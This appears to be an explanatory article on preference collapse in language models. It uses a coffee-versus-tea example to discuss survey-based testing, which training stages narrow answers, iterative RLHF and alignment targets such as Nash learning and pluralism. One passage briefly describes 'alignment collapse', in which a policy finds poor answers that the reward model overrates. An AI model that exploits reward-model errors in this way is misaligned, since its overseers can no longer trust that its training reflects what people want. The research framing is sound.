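Multiple-choice questions are easy to score and closely resemble the original survey. But *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options, and that correcting for this moves the answers towards an even split. Suppose a model always picks option A. It appears to have dropped tea if coffee is always A, but to choose coffee and tea equally often if the tester randomises the order. Neither result measures a preference, so the tester should report the shares for each order separately.

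The same paper cites research showing that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models often do not match the answers they give in text. Free text is closer to how people use a deployed model, and it avoids effects of option order. However, sorting the answers introduces errors, and the format differs from the survey, in which people chose from a list. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses OpinionQA to compare multiple-choice, rating-scale and open-ended formats with human answers. Using more than one format makes it easier to tell whether an answer is missing because of the model or because of how the question was asked.

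Refusals also have to be treated the same way in the survey results and the model's answers. One of the measures in that paper counts "Refused" as an answer, while Grief-Albert and colleagues removed refusals from the survey results and rescaled the remaining shares. If the tester removes refusals from people's answers but not from the model's, a model that often declines to answer will appear to underrepresent every view.

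*Probable but Not Valid* cites research in which models changed their answers after changes in wording that made no difference to people. Three hundred responses to "Please suggest a drink" therefore give a precise estimate of how often a model suggests tea, but only for that wording. Collecting ten responses to each of 30 wordings is better because it shows whether tea is missing in general or only with certain phrases.

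Temperature changes how often a model gives each answer, so a test at temperature zero can make any model look collapsed. Suppose a model chooses between coffee and tea with a single token, and the probabilities are 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1. At 1.5, tea's share rises to about 4.5%, and at 0.5 it falls to 0.01%. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so even an answer with a 49% probability never appears.

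Raising the temperature cannot fully correct a mismatch between a model's answers and people's. On OpinionQA, Jo found an average Wasserstein distance of 0.22 between people's answers and those of the small Llama model. The best single temperature for all questions reduced this to 0.17, and the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. Some error remained because temperature never changes which answer is more likely. If most people prefer tea but the model gives coffee a higher probability, no temperature will make tea its more frequent answer. For testing what users receive, the right temperature is the one the product uses.

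System prompts are instructions that a company places before the user's message, often without showing them to the user. The company can use them to keep answers brief, avoid political opinions or recommend its own products. The same model may therefore answer differently in a chat app and through the developer interface. If tea is missing only in the app, the system prompt or another product setting is more likely than training to be the cause. The tester should record which product and model version produced the answers, since either can change.

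Hedged answers are often the hardest to classify. Suppose 180 of 300 responses recommend only coffee, and the other 120 recommend coffee but mention tea as an alternative. Tea's share is 0% if the tester counts only the main recommendation, and 20% if each hedged answer counts half for coffee and half for tea. Dierking and colleagues' training method splits the weight of mixed answers between the perspectives those answers express.

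The better rule depends on the purpose. Counting only the main recommendation is closer to how a survey works when people have to pick one option, but a tea drinker may only need the response to mention tea. The tester can report the figures from both rules, along with the share of responses that mention tea at all (40%). Asking the model to choose only one drink would make its answers easier to compare with the survey, but the test would no longer measure how the model responds to someone who just asks for a suggestion.

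## At which stage of training was the preference lost?

RLHF is only one possible reason a deployed model almost never suggests tea. The pretraining text may rarely recommend tea, or the people who wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning may have preferred coffee. According to *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), the usual loss function for supervised fine-tuning often reduces diversity, and a model that becomes nearly certain of its answers at that stage can then undergo preference collapse during RLHF. The finished model's answers look equally narrow in all these cases.

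To narrow down the cause, developers can save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each training stage and give every copy the same prompts. Suppose tea's share of the answers is 24% in the base model, 10% after supervised fine-tuning and 3% after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning removed more percentage points (14 against 7), but reinforcement learning removed a larger fraction of the remaining tea answers (70% against 58%). Comparing only percentage points can therefore understate the effect of a later stage, because fewer tea answers are left for it to remove.

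The comparison also shows only what reinforcement learning did to a model that had already been fine-tuned. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* helps with this by studying 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Some went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn, and six went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The study also tests its reasoning models with the reasoning suppressed, to separate the effect of writing out a chain of thought from the effect of the trained weights.

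### Survey answers along the Tulu 3 sequence

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B from its base version through the three Tulu 3 checkpoints built on it, one each after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last method rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

Each model had to answer as if it were a particular respondent to the World Values Survey. The prompt described the respondent in about 60 words, with details such as age, sex, country, religion and broad values, and the model returned a number on the question's scale. The test paired respondents from 12 countries with six questions on subjects such as the importance of family and confidence in the government, for a total of 10,000 pairs.

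The main measure is a spread ratio:

spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

Ziaei calculated the ratio for each combination of country and question, then averaged the results. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as people's, and 0 means the model gave every respondent the same answer.

| Checkpoint | Spread ratio (95% interval) | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
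|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 (1.08 to 1.43) | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 (0.46 to 0.71) | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 0.64 (0.52 to 0.78) | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Verifiable rewards | 0.60 (0.48 to 0.73) | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ratio by 0.63 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.74), which is about half of the base model's spread. DPO restored 0.05, and the last stage reversed most of that gain. The differences between the three Tulu checkpoints are small compared with their intervals. The gap between Western countries and the rest also appeared at supervised fine-tuning.

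The base model's answers were more spread out than people's, so part of the fall brought them closer to the human level. But fine-tuning overshot, taking the spread from 0.22 above that level to 0.41 below it. The average Wasserstein distance from people's answers rose from 0.52 to 0.71, while accuracy in predicting individual answers rose by only 0.9 percentage points.

The largest change coincides with a change in prompt format. The base model has no chat format, so it received the question as plain text to complete, while the Tulu checkpoints received it as a chat. Some of the 0.63 may come from this difference.

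The spread ratio also doesn't measure the shares that define preference collapse. Ziaei had each model give its single most likely answer to each prompt, so all the spread comes from differences between the described respondents. Preference collapse concerns repeated answers to one prompt. If a model gives every respondent a 30% chance of choosing tea and a 70% chance of choosing coffee, matching the population, its most likely answer is always coffee and its spread ratio is 0. A model that always chooses tea for people over 60 and coffee for everyone else could have a ratio of 1, although it never varies its answer to any one prompt.

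For this reason, a ratio below 1 does not prove that a preference was lost. Ziaei estimates that a predictor giving the best average answer for each description would have a ratio of only about 0.31. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of taking the most likely answer hardly changed the ratio for two models that Ziaei trained further on survey data. Ziaei does not repeat this check on the Tulu checkpoints in the table.

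A ratio of 1 can also hide a missing answer. If people split evenly among options 1, 2 and 3, a model that answers 1 in 79% of cases and 3 in the other 21% has the same standard deviation as they do but never gives the middle answer.

### A different pattern in OLMo-2

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared four checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a smaller open model that went through the same kinds of training in the same order. They asked each checkpoint to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Their score, based on Wasserstein distance, is 100 when the stated percentages match the survey exactly.

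| Survey | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor (science and health) | 82.2 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| OpinionQA (American opinion) | 82.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| World Values Survey | 84.5 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 86.6 |

On two of the three surveys, supervised fine-tuning did the most damage, as it did for Tulu 3. On the World Values Survey, it brought the stated percentages closer to people's answers. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that OLMo's post-training data happened to match the people in that survey better than those in the other two. This result doesn't conflict with Ziaei's, which used the same survey, because Ziaei's ratio measures the models' own answers rather than the percentages they state.

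The researchers also collected five single answers per question, and those scores point to different stages. On OpinionQA, the largest fall came at the last stage, from 81.5 to 72.3. On the World Values Survey, the final checkpoint matched people better than the base model did (74.9 against 70.7). Five answers give a very rough estimate of a distribution, and the published scores cover only the tenth of the questions that the researchers held out for testing, a handful per survey. The OLMo-2 results are therefore weak evidence about any particular stage, but they are a reason not to generalise from Tulu 3.

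*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) concludes that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently tend towards collapse. Before fine-tuning, some models give answers that are too uniform for a given dataset and others give answers that are too varied. Fine-tuning can bring both closer to the variety in the dataset. If so, a developer who finds that tea disappeared during supervised fine-tuning should check the example answers before blaming the method.

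### An early defence of RLHF

Researchers argued about which stage was responsible before they had open checkpoints like these. A post on the LessWrong forum, "Mysteries of mode collapse", reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave oddly uniform answers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, it strongly favoured 97. Many readers blamed RLHF, but it later emerged that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples.

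*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from the time of GPT-4's release in 2023, compared this model with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not favour 97. Across four prompts that asked for a random number, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

The post also argues mathematically that the KL penalty should keep an RLHF model about as varied as the model it started from, because two distributions with a small KL divergence must have similar entropy. The argument holds for total entropy, but the penalty gives a minority preference little protection. If the reference policy recommends tea 30% of the time, dropping tea completely adds only −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, to the divergence of a whole answer. Even the Llama-2-7B policy from Xiao and colleagues, which had hardly changed,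 diverged by about 1 per answer.

The post acknowledges that its evidence was thin. It covers a few prompts, and OpenAI's interface did not report the probabilities of all tokens. GPT-4's technical report, published later, showed that RLHF had made that model's probabilities less well calibrated. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003's poems were far more alike than text-davinci-002's, and pointed out that entropy per token can look normal even if every story ends in a wedding party, because the model can still word each sentence in many ways. A preference for 97 also isn't a view that anyone holds, so the post doesn't settle the question of preference collapse.

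### What the checkpoints say about the theory

In Xiao and colleagues' theory, the KL-penalised objective passes on the reference policy's biases. Tulu 3 fits this in one respect, since its answers were already narrow after supervised fine-tuning and the later stages did not widen them. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified problem with a fixed list of possible answers. It finds that reinforcement learning makes diversity collapse without a KL penalty, and that even with the penalty the final policy cannot be more diverse than the starting one. That limit can't hold for every reward, because a reward that favours a rare answer can even out a lopsided policy. But the result still means developers should not expect reinforcement learning to repair a narrow starting point.

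Tulu 3 does not test the other half of the theory, in which a weak penalty magnifies the majority's advantage, because none of its stages trained a policy against a reward model of human preferences. DPO has the same optimum as KL-penalised RLHF, but its effect on a survey question depends on what the model learned about that question from the comparisons. If the model learned nothing about it, the formula predicts no change, which is close to what Ziaei found.

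In another of Ziaei's experiments, reinforcement learning did remove spread. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B with GRPO and rewarded each answer according to how common it was among people in the same country. The best policy under this reward is again to give the most common answer every time, rather than to reproduce the population's range of answers. The spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. When the reward instead depended on matching the individual respondent's answer, the ratio fell only to 0.70. The algorithm and the starting model were the same, so the reward probably accounts for most of the difference.

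### A worked audit

Besides comparing checkpoints, a developer with access to every model can calculate what would have happened if one part of the training had been different. In this example, which uses invented figures, the prompt is "Please suggest a drink", the answer classes are coffee and tea, and β is 1.

| Source | Share of tea | How the tester measured it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30% (± 4.5 points) | 400 raters |
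| Reward model | 22% | Matched pairs of answers |
| Reference policy | 10% | Repeated samples |
| Trained policy | 3.1% | 31 of 1,000 samples |

The reward model's 22% is outside the raters' margin of error, so it probably undervalues tea. The reference policy undervalues it much more. To predict the trained policy's share, the tester multiplies the odds of tea in the reference policy by the odds in the reward model:

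(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.22 / 0.78) = 0.031, which is a share of 3.0%

The 95% interval for the observed 3.1% runs from about 2.2% to 4.4%, so the prediction fits. Reinforcement learning produced roughly the result its objective implies, so the tester does not need to suspect a fault in the optimisation, but should still repeat the calculation on many prompts. A share of 3.1% would count as preference collapse with a threshold of 5%, but not 1%.

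The next table uses the same formula to predict tea's share with a better reward model, a better reference policy, or both.

| | Reference policy at 10% tea | Reference policy at 30% tea | Reference policy at 50% tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model at 22% tea | 3.0% | 10.8% | 22% |
| Reward model at 30% tea | 4.5% | 15.5% | 30% |

On its own, a perfect reward model would raise tea's share only from 3.0% to 4.5%. A uniform reference policy, which recommends coffee and tea equally often, would raise it to 22% on its own. If the reference policy is already uniform, correcting the reward model adds 8 points, from 22% to 30%. The reward model therefore accounts for either 1.5 or 8 of the 27 missing points, depending on which problem the developer corrects first.

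This happens because each error multiplies the odds of tea, so its effect in percentage points depends on tea's starting share. Improving the reward model raises the odds by about half in both cases, but this adds very little when the share is very small. In log odds, the errors add, so the order doesn't matter, and the reward model accounts for 16% of the shortfall and the reference policy for 84%. Averaging the percentage-point effects over the two orders gives a similar split, about 18% and 82%. A report that attributes the loss to one stage should state which method it used.

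A developer might improve the reward model, train again, see tea rise by only 1.5 points and wrongly conclude that the original reward model was fine.

The middle column shows that even if both the reference policy and the reward model matched people exactly, at 30% tea, the trained policy would recommend tea only 15.5% of the time. This is because the objective counts the majority's advantage twice, once in the starting probabilities and again in the reward. Fine-tuning on perfectly representative examples would therefore not be enough to preserve the minority's share.

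A uniform reference policy is a useful comparison, but supervised fine-tuning is unlikely to produce one, so the base checkpoint is a more realistic choice. If the base model recommended tea 24% of the time and fine-tuning had not changed that rate, the formula predicts a rate of 8.2% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples therefore lowered the finished model's rate by about 5 percentage points, which the developer can address by changing the examples.

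### When the policy's answers train the next reward model

The audit treats training as a single round. In iterative RLHF, the developer collects new comparisons between answers from the current policy, retrains the reward model on them, and trains the policy again. Answers that the policy no longer produces can therefore disappear from the comparison data as well.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) models this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing answers, and the reward model follows by learning from them. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed while it updates the policy. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term, which measures how the policy's answers will change the next reward model. In the resulting failure, which they call "alignment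 collapse", the policy finds poor answers that the reward model overrates, and the feedback on those answers reinforces the error.

New labels ought to correct an overrated answer. Small-scale experiments suggest that collapse is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. A single reward function of any size is similarly limited when groups disagree, although the experiments did not test this case.

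In its simplest form, their correction to an answer's reward is

−(reward − true value) × sensitivity

where sensitivity measures how strongly training on the answer would change its own reward. Overrated answers lose reward and underrated answers gain it. Nobody knows the true value in practice, so a second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed when it was last retrained.

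They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B over 500 rounds, with another small language model standing in for human raters. A third model judged answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the simulated raters' preferences beat ordinary iterative RLHF in 63% of comparisons, and the practical version beat it in 55%. These gains in answer quality are modest, and the test was small in scale. The correction might also help a minority answer that the reward model underrates, but the experiments did not measure minority shares.

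A simpler problem may matter more for minority preferences. Gauthier and colleagues note that developers can apply the KL penalty to the policy from the previous round instead of the original reference policy. In the worked audit, each round would then multiply the odds of tea by 0.28 again, even if the reward model stayed the same. The last column assumes the developer draws both answers in each comparison from the newly trained policy.

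| Round | Tea in the reference policy | Tea after training | Coffee–tea pairs in the next 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.0% | 589 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 174 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.25% | 50 |

If the original reference policy stayed in place, tea would remain at 3.0% in every round. With a perfect reward model, tea would still decline, but more slowly, reaching 0.9% after three rounds. Meanwhile, the coffee–tea pairs that could correct the reward model become scarcer. With 50 such pairs, the typical error in estimating a 30% preference is more than 6 percentage points. Drawing one of the two answers from the original reference policy, as Gauthier and colleagues do in their analysis of comparisons, would keep coffee–tea pairs at about 10% or more of all pairs.

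In *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, the first model was given a trait such as misalignment, and each later model was trained on its predecessor's outputs. The trait usually faded or stayed the same, and it rarely grew. But copying outputs is different from selecting them, and in the table the reward pushes tea down. *The Alignment Game* analyses repeated selection, in which a model's owner filters its outputs and the public then chooses which ones to share. The outcome depends on how closely the owner's preferences match the public's, and one of the three possible outcomes is a collapse to consensus.

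A repeated audit should therefore use the same prompts in every round and record all four shares, not just the policy's. It should also record which reference policy the KL penalty uses, because the same β has very different effects when that policy changes. A drop in the number of comparisons that include a tea answer can be an early warning, because it starts before the reward model could have learned anything wrong. Scoring a fixed set of coffee and tea answers with each new reward model shows whether their relative scores are drifting, even after the policy has stopped producing tea answers.

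*When and How Human Curation Backfires* points out that models often train on text from other models, so a developer's data may contain another company's narrow answers. Raters' preferences may also change. If people get used to an assistant that only suggests coffee, a survey from before its release will no longer describe them, and a new survey may partly measure the assistant's influence. Surveying both people who use the assistant and people who don't would help separate that influence from the preferences people hold independently.

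## Is a departure from the population's proportions a fault?

A developer who knows which stage of training removed tea from the model's recommendations still has to decide whether to restore it. Preference matching treats the population's or the reward model's proportions as the target. There are good arguments for other targets too, and under some of them, always recommending coffee is correct.

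*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a model can serve people who disagree. Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the population's proportions. Overton pluralism means covering the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. Steerable pluralism means adopting a particular perspective on request. Two older targets, majority rule and the greatest average satisfaction, do not require varied answers.

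### How many people get the drink they want?

Suppose again that 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, that everyone's preference is equally strong, and that a user is satisfied if the model suggests their preferred drink. If the model makes one suggestion per user, a policy that matches these proportions satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of users, while always suggesting coffee satisfies 70%.

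Now suppose the model makes two independent suggestions and the user picks one. Under the matching policy, coffee drinkers miss out only if both suggestions are tea (9% of the time), and tea drinkers only if both are coffee (49%). The policy therefore satisfies 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 79% of users, while always recommending coffee still satisfies 70%.

| Policy | All users, one suggestion | Tea drinkers, one suggestion | All users, two suggestions | Tea drinkers, two suggestions |
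|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 70% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 30% tea | 58% | 30% | 79% | 51% |
| 50% tea | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| One of each | – | – | 100% | 100% |

Matching the population's proportions lowers satisfaction by 12 points with one suggestion and raises it by 9 with two. With two drinks and two independent suggestions, a 30% share of tea satisfies the most people. This best share matches the population's partly by coincidence. With three suggestions the best share is about 40%, and with three or more drinks the best shares are generally not proportional even for two suggestions.

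A chat assistant usually gives one response, but users can ask for another. If they ask in the same conversation, the model has its first response in context and can offer something different. This case is closer to the last row of the table.

The table also shows that matching treats people unequally. With one suggestion, a coffee drinker is more than twice as likely as a tea drinker to get the right drink. If the target were to protect the worst-off group, as in *MaxMin-RLHF*, the even split would be best here.

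### The case for proportions

Kim and colleagues defend matching on grounds of stability, which could justify it even if it satisfies fewer people with one suggestion. Without a penalty, RLHF recommends only coffee when 51% of people prefer it and only tea when 49% do. If the true split is 51 to 49 in favor of coffee and a developer asks 400 people, tea will lead in the sample about a third of the time. The majority-seeking policy would then recommend only tea instead of only coffee, while a matching policy would typically be off by two or three percentage points.

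A second argument is that when a small change in the votes can decide the whole outcome, a group has more to gain by misreporting its preferences. Kim and colleagues simulated groups misreporting their preferences in an experiment with film rankings. On average, the group's favourite film gained 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, but less than 0.1 under one version of the method Kim and colleagues propose.

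Their method gives each answer a probability proportional to the largest share of people who could have it as their favourite. An adjustable setting then moves the policy towards the majority's choice. At the proportional end, the policy's film beat a randomly chosen one in 60% of comparisons, and every film received a probability of at least 49% of its true share. At the other end, the policy won 78% of comparisons, the same as RLHF, but at least one film that some people liked best received zero probability.

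Proportionality led to a much smaller loss in some of the paper's tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which measured how often people would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Lowest fraction of true share, proportional | Lowest fraction of true share, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
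| Style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The people in these tests were simulated. In the expertise and style tests, GPT-4.1 both made the comparisons and classified the answers. The colour test is cleaner because the researchers read the shares directly from the model's probabilities. It shows a large loss in win rate, and even the proportional version left one colour with only 9% of its share.

Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can both always pick the majority's winner and guarantee every answer some fraction of the share of people who prefer it. If 51% of people prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea, majority rule never picks tea, so a developer has to choose between the two targets.

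### Average satisfaction

The average satisfaction from one suggestion is a weighted average of the satisfaction from each drink, so no mixture can beat the best single drink. Anyone who wants the greatest average satisfaction should therefore accept a policy that always suggests the same drink, though that drink may not be the majority's choice.

Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. The 70% who prefer coffee hardly care, and get 0.2 from coffee and 0.1 from tea. The other 30% get 1 from tea and nothing from coffee. Always recommending coffee gives an average of 0.14, while always recommending tea gives 0.37. The policy that maximizes average satisfaction would therefore drop the majority's preference completely.

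Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average satisfaction a training method can lose because it learns from comparisons. They define

distortion = highest achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction under the trained policy

and take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example, a policy that always recommends coffee has a ratio of 0.37/0.14, or about 2.6.

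They assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B with probability equal to the logistic function of s × (satisfaction from A − satisfaction from B). The number s measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With s = 10, the coffee drinkers in the example choose coffee only 73% of the time, because their preference is weak, while the tea drinkers almost never choose it. Coffee gets 51% of the votes, so RLHF without a penalty would always recommend it.

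Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2 for some population. At s = 5, even the best method can deliver as little as 39% of the achievable satisfaction. Without a KL limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, the distortion of RLHF is at least about s and at most a multiple of s². With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. It has no upper bound if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently.

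The exponential result depends on allowing the compared answers to come from a different distribution than the reference policy. Answers the policy would almost never give can then affect the fitted rewards of the answers it does give. This condition may not hold in practice, since developers often draw comparisons from the model they are training, which leaves less room for a mismatch. The results are also worst cases, not estimates of how much satisfaction RLHF loses with ordinary preference data.

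Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, has the lowest possible distortion, about s/2, with or without a KL limit. But this guarantee covers average satisfaction and doesn't protect minorities. In the drink example, Nash learning without a penalty would also recommend coffee every time.

### Majority rule and Nash learning

Nash learning, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, instead of using a reward for each answer. It then looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two copies of the language model compete to give the answer that people prefer.

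Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that this policy gives only one answer if a majority prefers that answer to each alternative, and otherwise mixes at least three. This assumes that no two answers are exactly tied and that the KL penalty is close to zero. With only coffee and tea, one of them must then have a majority, so Nash learning drops the other.

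A mixture requires a majority cycle among the top answers. For example, suppose 45% of people rank coffee first, tea second and juice last, 35% rank tea first, juice second and coffee last, and 20% rank juice first, coffee second and tea last. Coffee beats tea with 65% of the votes, tea beats juice with 80%, and juice beats coffee with 55%.

| Drink | People's favourite | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
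| Coffee | 45% | 60% |
| Tea | 35% | 10% |
| Juice | 20% | 30% |

The Nash policy keeps every drink, but gives tea less than a third of its share in the population and juice more than its share. These proportions are meant to prevent any rival from winning more than half the time, rather than to represent people's favourites.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under the Luce model, an answer that beats all others becomes less likely to exist as the number of answers grows. They are optimistic about minority preferences because this means a language model should nearly always mix answers.

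This optimism does not apply to classes of answers. When Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of rankings of three answers, only about 6% produced a cycle, and Nash learning would give a single answer in the rest. Even when Nash learning gives a mixture of answers, the mixture can leave out tea altogether if 70% of people prefer every coffee suggestion to every tea suggestion.

This follows from a property that Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. The Nash policy uses only answers from the smallest group whose members each beat every answer outside it. They note that mixing within this group preserves the diversity of preferences "at least partially", but in this example it does not preserve the tea drinkers' preference at all.

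In ordinary Nash learning, the payoff is the proportion of people who prefer one answer to another. Shi and colleagues also consider replacing this payoff with a smooth function of that proportion. They prove that no such function makes the matching policy the game's unique solution for every set of target shares and every number of answers.

Matching is possible if the payoff may depend on the number of answers, n. One such payoff for answer i against answer j is −(share of j / share of i), with n added when the two answers are the same. For 70% coffee and 30% tea, the payoffs are:

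| | Opponent suggests coffee | Opponent suggests tea |
|---|---|---|
| Policy suggests coffee | 1 | −0.43 |
| Policy suggests tea | −2.33 | 1 |

A policy that recommends tea 30% of the time has an expected payoff of zero against either suggestion. Any other share of tea does worse against one of them, so matching the population's proportions is the best choice. But n, the number of possible responses, is enormous and unknown for a language model. The theorem also covers only changes to the payoff, so it does not rule out adding a term like the entropy regulariser from Xiao and colleagues.

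### Designing for several suggestions

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, define a target that depends on k, the number of answers the model gives. The user picks one of the k answers, and a rival model gives a single answer. They look for a policy that does well against every rival, meaning that a large share of users like at least one of the k answers as much as the rival's.

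The highest share a policy can guarantee for every population is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one answer, 67% for two and 75% for three. The proof that a policy can achieve this starts with k + 1 independent answers from the same policy. None has an advantage over the others, so the chance that a user strictly prefers the last one to all the rest is at most 1/(k + 1). No policy can guarantee more, because if people's rankings of a very large number of answers are random, a rival can almost always offer an answer that the k suggestions leave out.

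The guarantee protects any minority larger than 1/(k + 1) of people, because a policy that never gives the minority's favorite answer would fail against a rival that always does. Always recommending coffee therefore passes with two suggestions, because the 70% who prefer coffee exceed the 67% required, but fails with three, where 75% is required. Protecting a 10% minority takes at least ten suggestions.

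Nash learning cannot provide this guarantee in general. If 51% of people prefer coffee, it recommends coffee every time, so a hundred suggestions satisfy no more people than one does. Cai and Zheng instead propose a game with k + 1 copies of the model, in which a copy wins if the user prefers its answer to all the others'. For two suggestions in the 70 to 30 example, the solution is to recommend tea about 40% of the time. This policy satisfies 78% of users, slightly fewer than matching does. But whichever single drink a rival suggests, at least 89% of users like one of the policy's suggestions at least as much, compared with 85% for matching.

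The contrast with Nash learning depends on how the game scores ties. Nash learning normally counts two identical answers as half a win each, whereas Cai and Zheng count a tie as a full win for the policy they are evaluating. Under that rule, the best policy in the drink example recommends tea exactly 30% of the time even with one suggestion, because matching its rival's answer counts as a win.

The paper contains no experiments. For more than two copies of the model, it also does not prove that ordinary training converges to the solution. Its guarantee applies to a random choice among all the policies saved during training, and storing them all would take a lot of space for a large model.

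### Covering every view or adapting to the user

A single response can also include both drinks, for example by recommending coffee and mentioning tea as an alternative. This would satisfy everyone in the example without anyone needing to know the population's proportions. It works less well when the model has to act, such as by ordering the drink. Long lists of views can also be tiresome, and giving each view equal space can make a rare opinion look common. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

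Adapting to each user avoids these problems if the model knows what the user wants. Suppose it guesses correctly for 80% of coffee drinkers and 80% of tea drinkers. It then satisfies 80% of users with one suggestion, more than it would by always recommending coffee. Tea makes up 38% of its answers, although only 30% of users prefer tea. A test of proportions would therefore find an excess of tea, even though the model serves both groups better than a matching policy would.

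The opposite error is also possible, because a neutral prompt does not show what the model recommends to people who have said they like tea. Kim and colleagues point out that many methods for serving different groups need group labels, which developers often don't have.

### When should an answer be missing?

The definition of preference collapse excludes questions with a single correct answer, but many questions mix fact and opinion. Whether a city should add fluoride to its water depends partly on what fluoride does to teeth and partly on whether a government should medicate people without their consent. A model can leave out false claims about fluoride and still include the objection about consent.

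Harmful requests are another exception, because other people's interests count as well as those of the person asking. If 10% of people would like help harassing a neighbour, that is no reason to help in 10% of cases. The same reasoning applies to some opinions, such as support for barring an ethnic group from housing, although people disagree about which ones.

Votes alone cannot show which prompts are contested. A 70 to 30 split over coffee and tea looks the same in the data as a 70 to 30 split over the capital of Australia. Somebody has to judge whether more than one answer is acceptable. The developer has an interest in that judgement, because classifying an awkward question as factual removes it from the test. The judgement can also differ between countries.

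A tester can limit this discretion by finalizing the list of prompts before seeing any of the model's answers. People with different political and cultural backgrounds can label each prompt as factual, contested or harmful. If they disagree about a prompt, the tester can report its results separately, so readers who would label it differently can see how much the conclusion changes.

### What each target would flag

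Suppose 30% of people prefer tea, but when a model is given a neutral prompt, 1% of its answers recommend only tea and the rest recommend only coffee. Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is meant to do.

| Target | What to measure | Is 1% tea a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the population | Tea's share of answers against its share of people | Yes |
| Greatest average satisfaction | How much each group gains from each drink | Only if tea has the higher average |
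| Majority rule | Whether the model gives the majority's choice | No, but 30% tea would be |
| Covering reasonable views | How many responses mention tea | Yes |
| Adapting to users | What the model recommends to known tea drinkers | Not if they get tea |
| Several suggestions | How many sets of k suggestions include tea | Depends on k |

In the last row, where tea has a 1% share, about 2% of pairs of independent suggestions would include tea, as would about 10% of sets of ten. Cai and Zheng's guarantee would allow the 1% share with two suggestions but not with three.

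Tea's share of the answers is not enough to assess most of these targets. If a tester also records how often responses mention tea and what the model recommends to users who say they prefer tea, readers can apply more than one target to the same results. Average satisfaction is the hardest to assess because it requires asking people how much they care about the choice as well as which drink they prefer.
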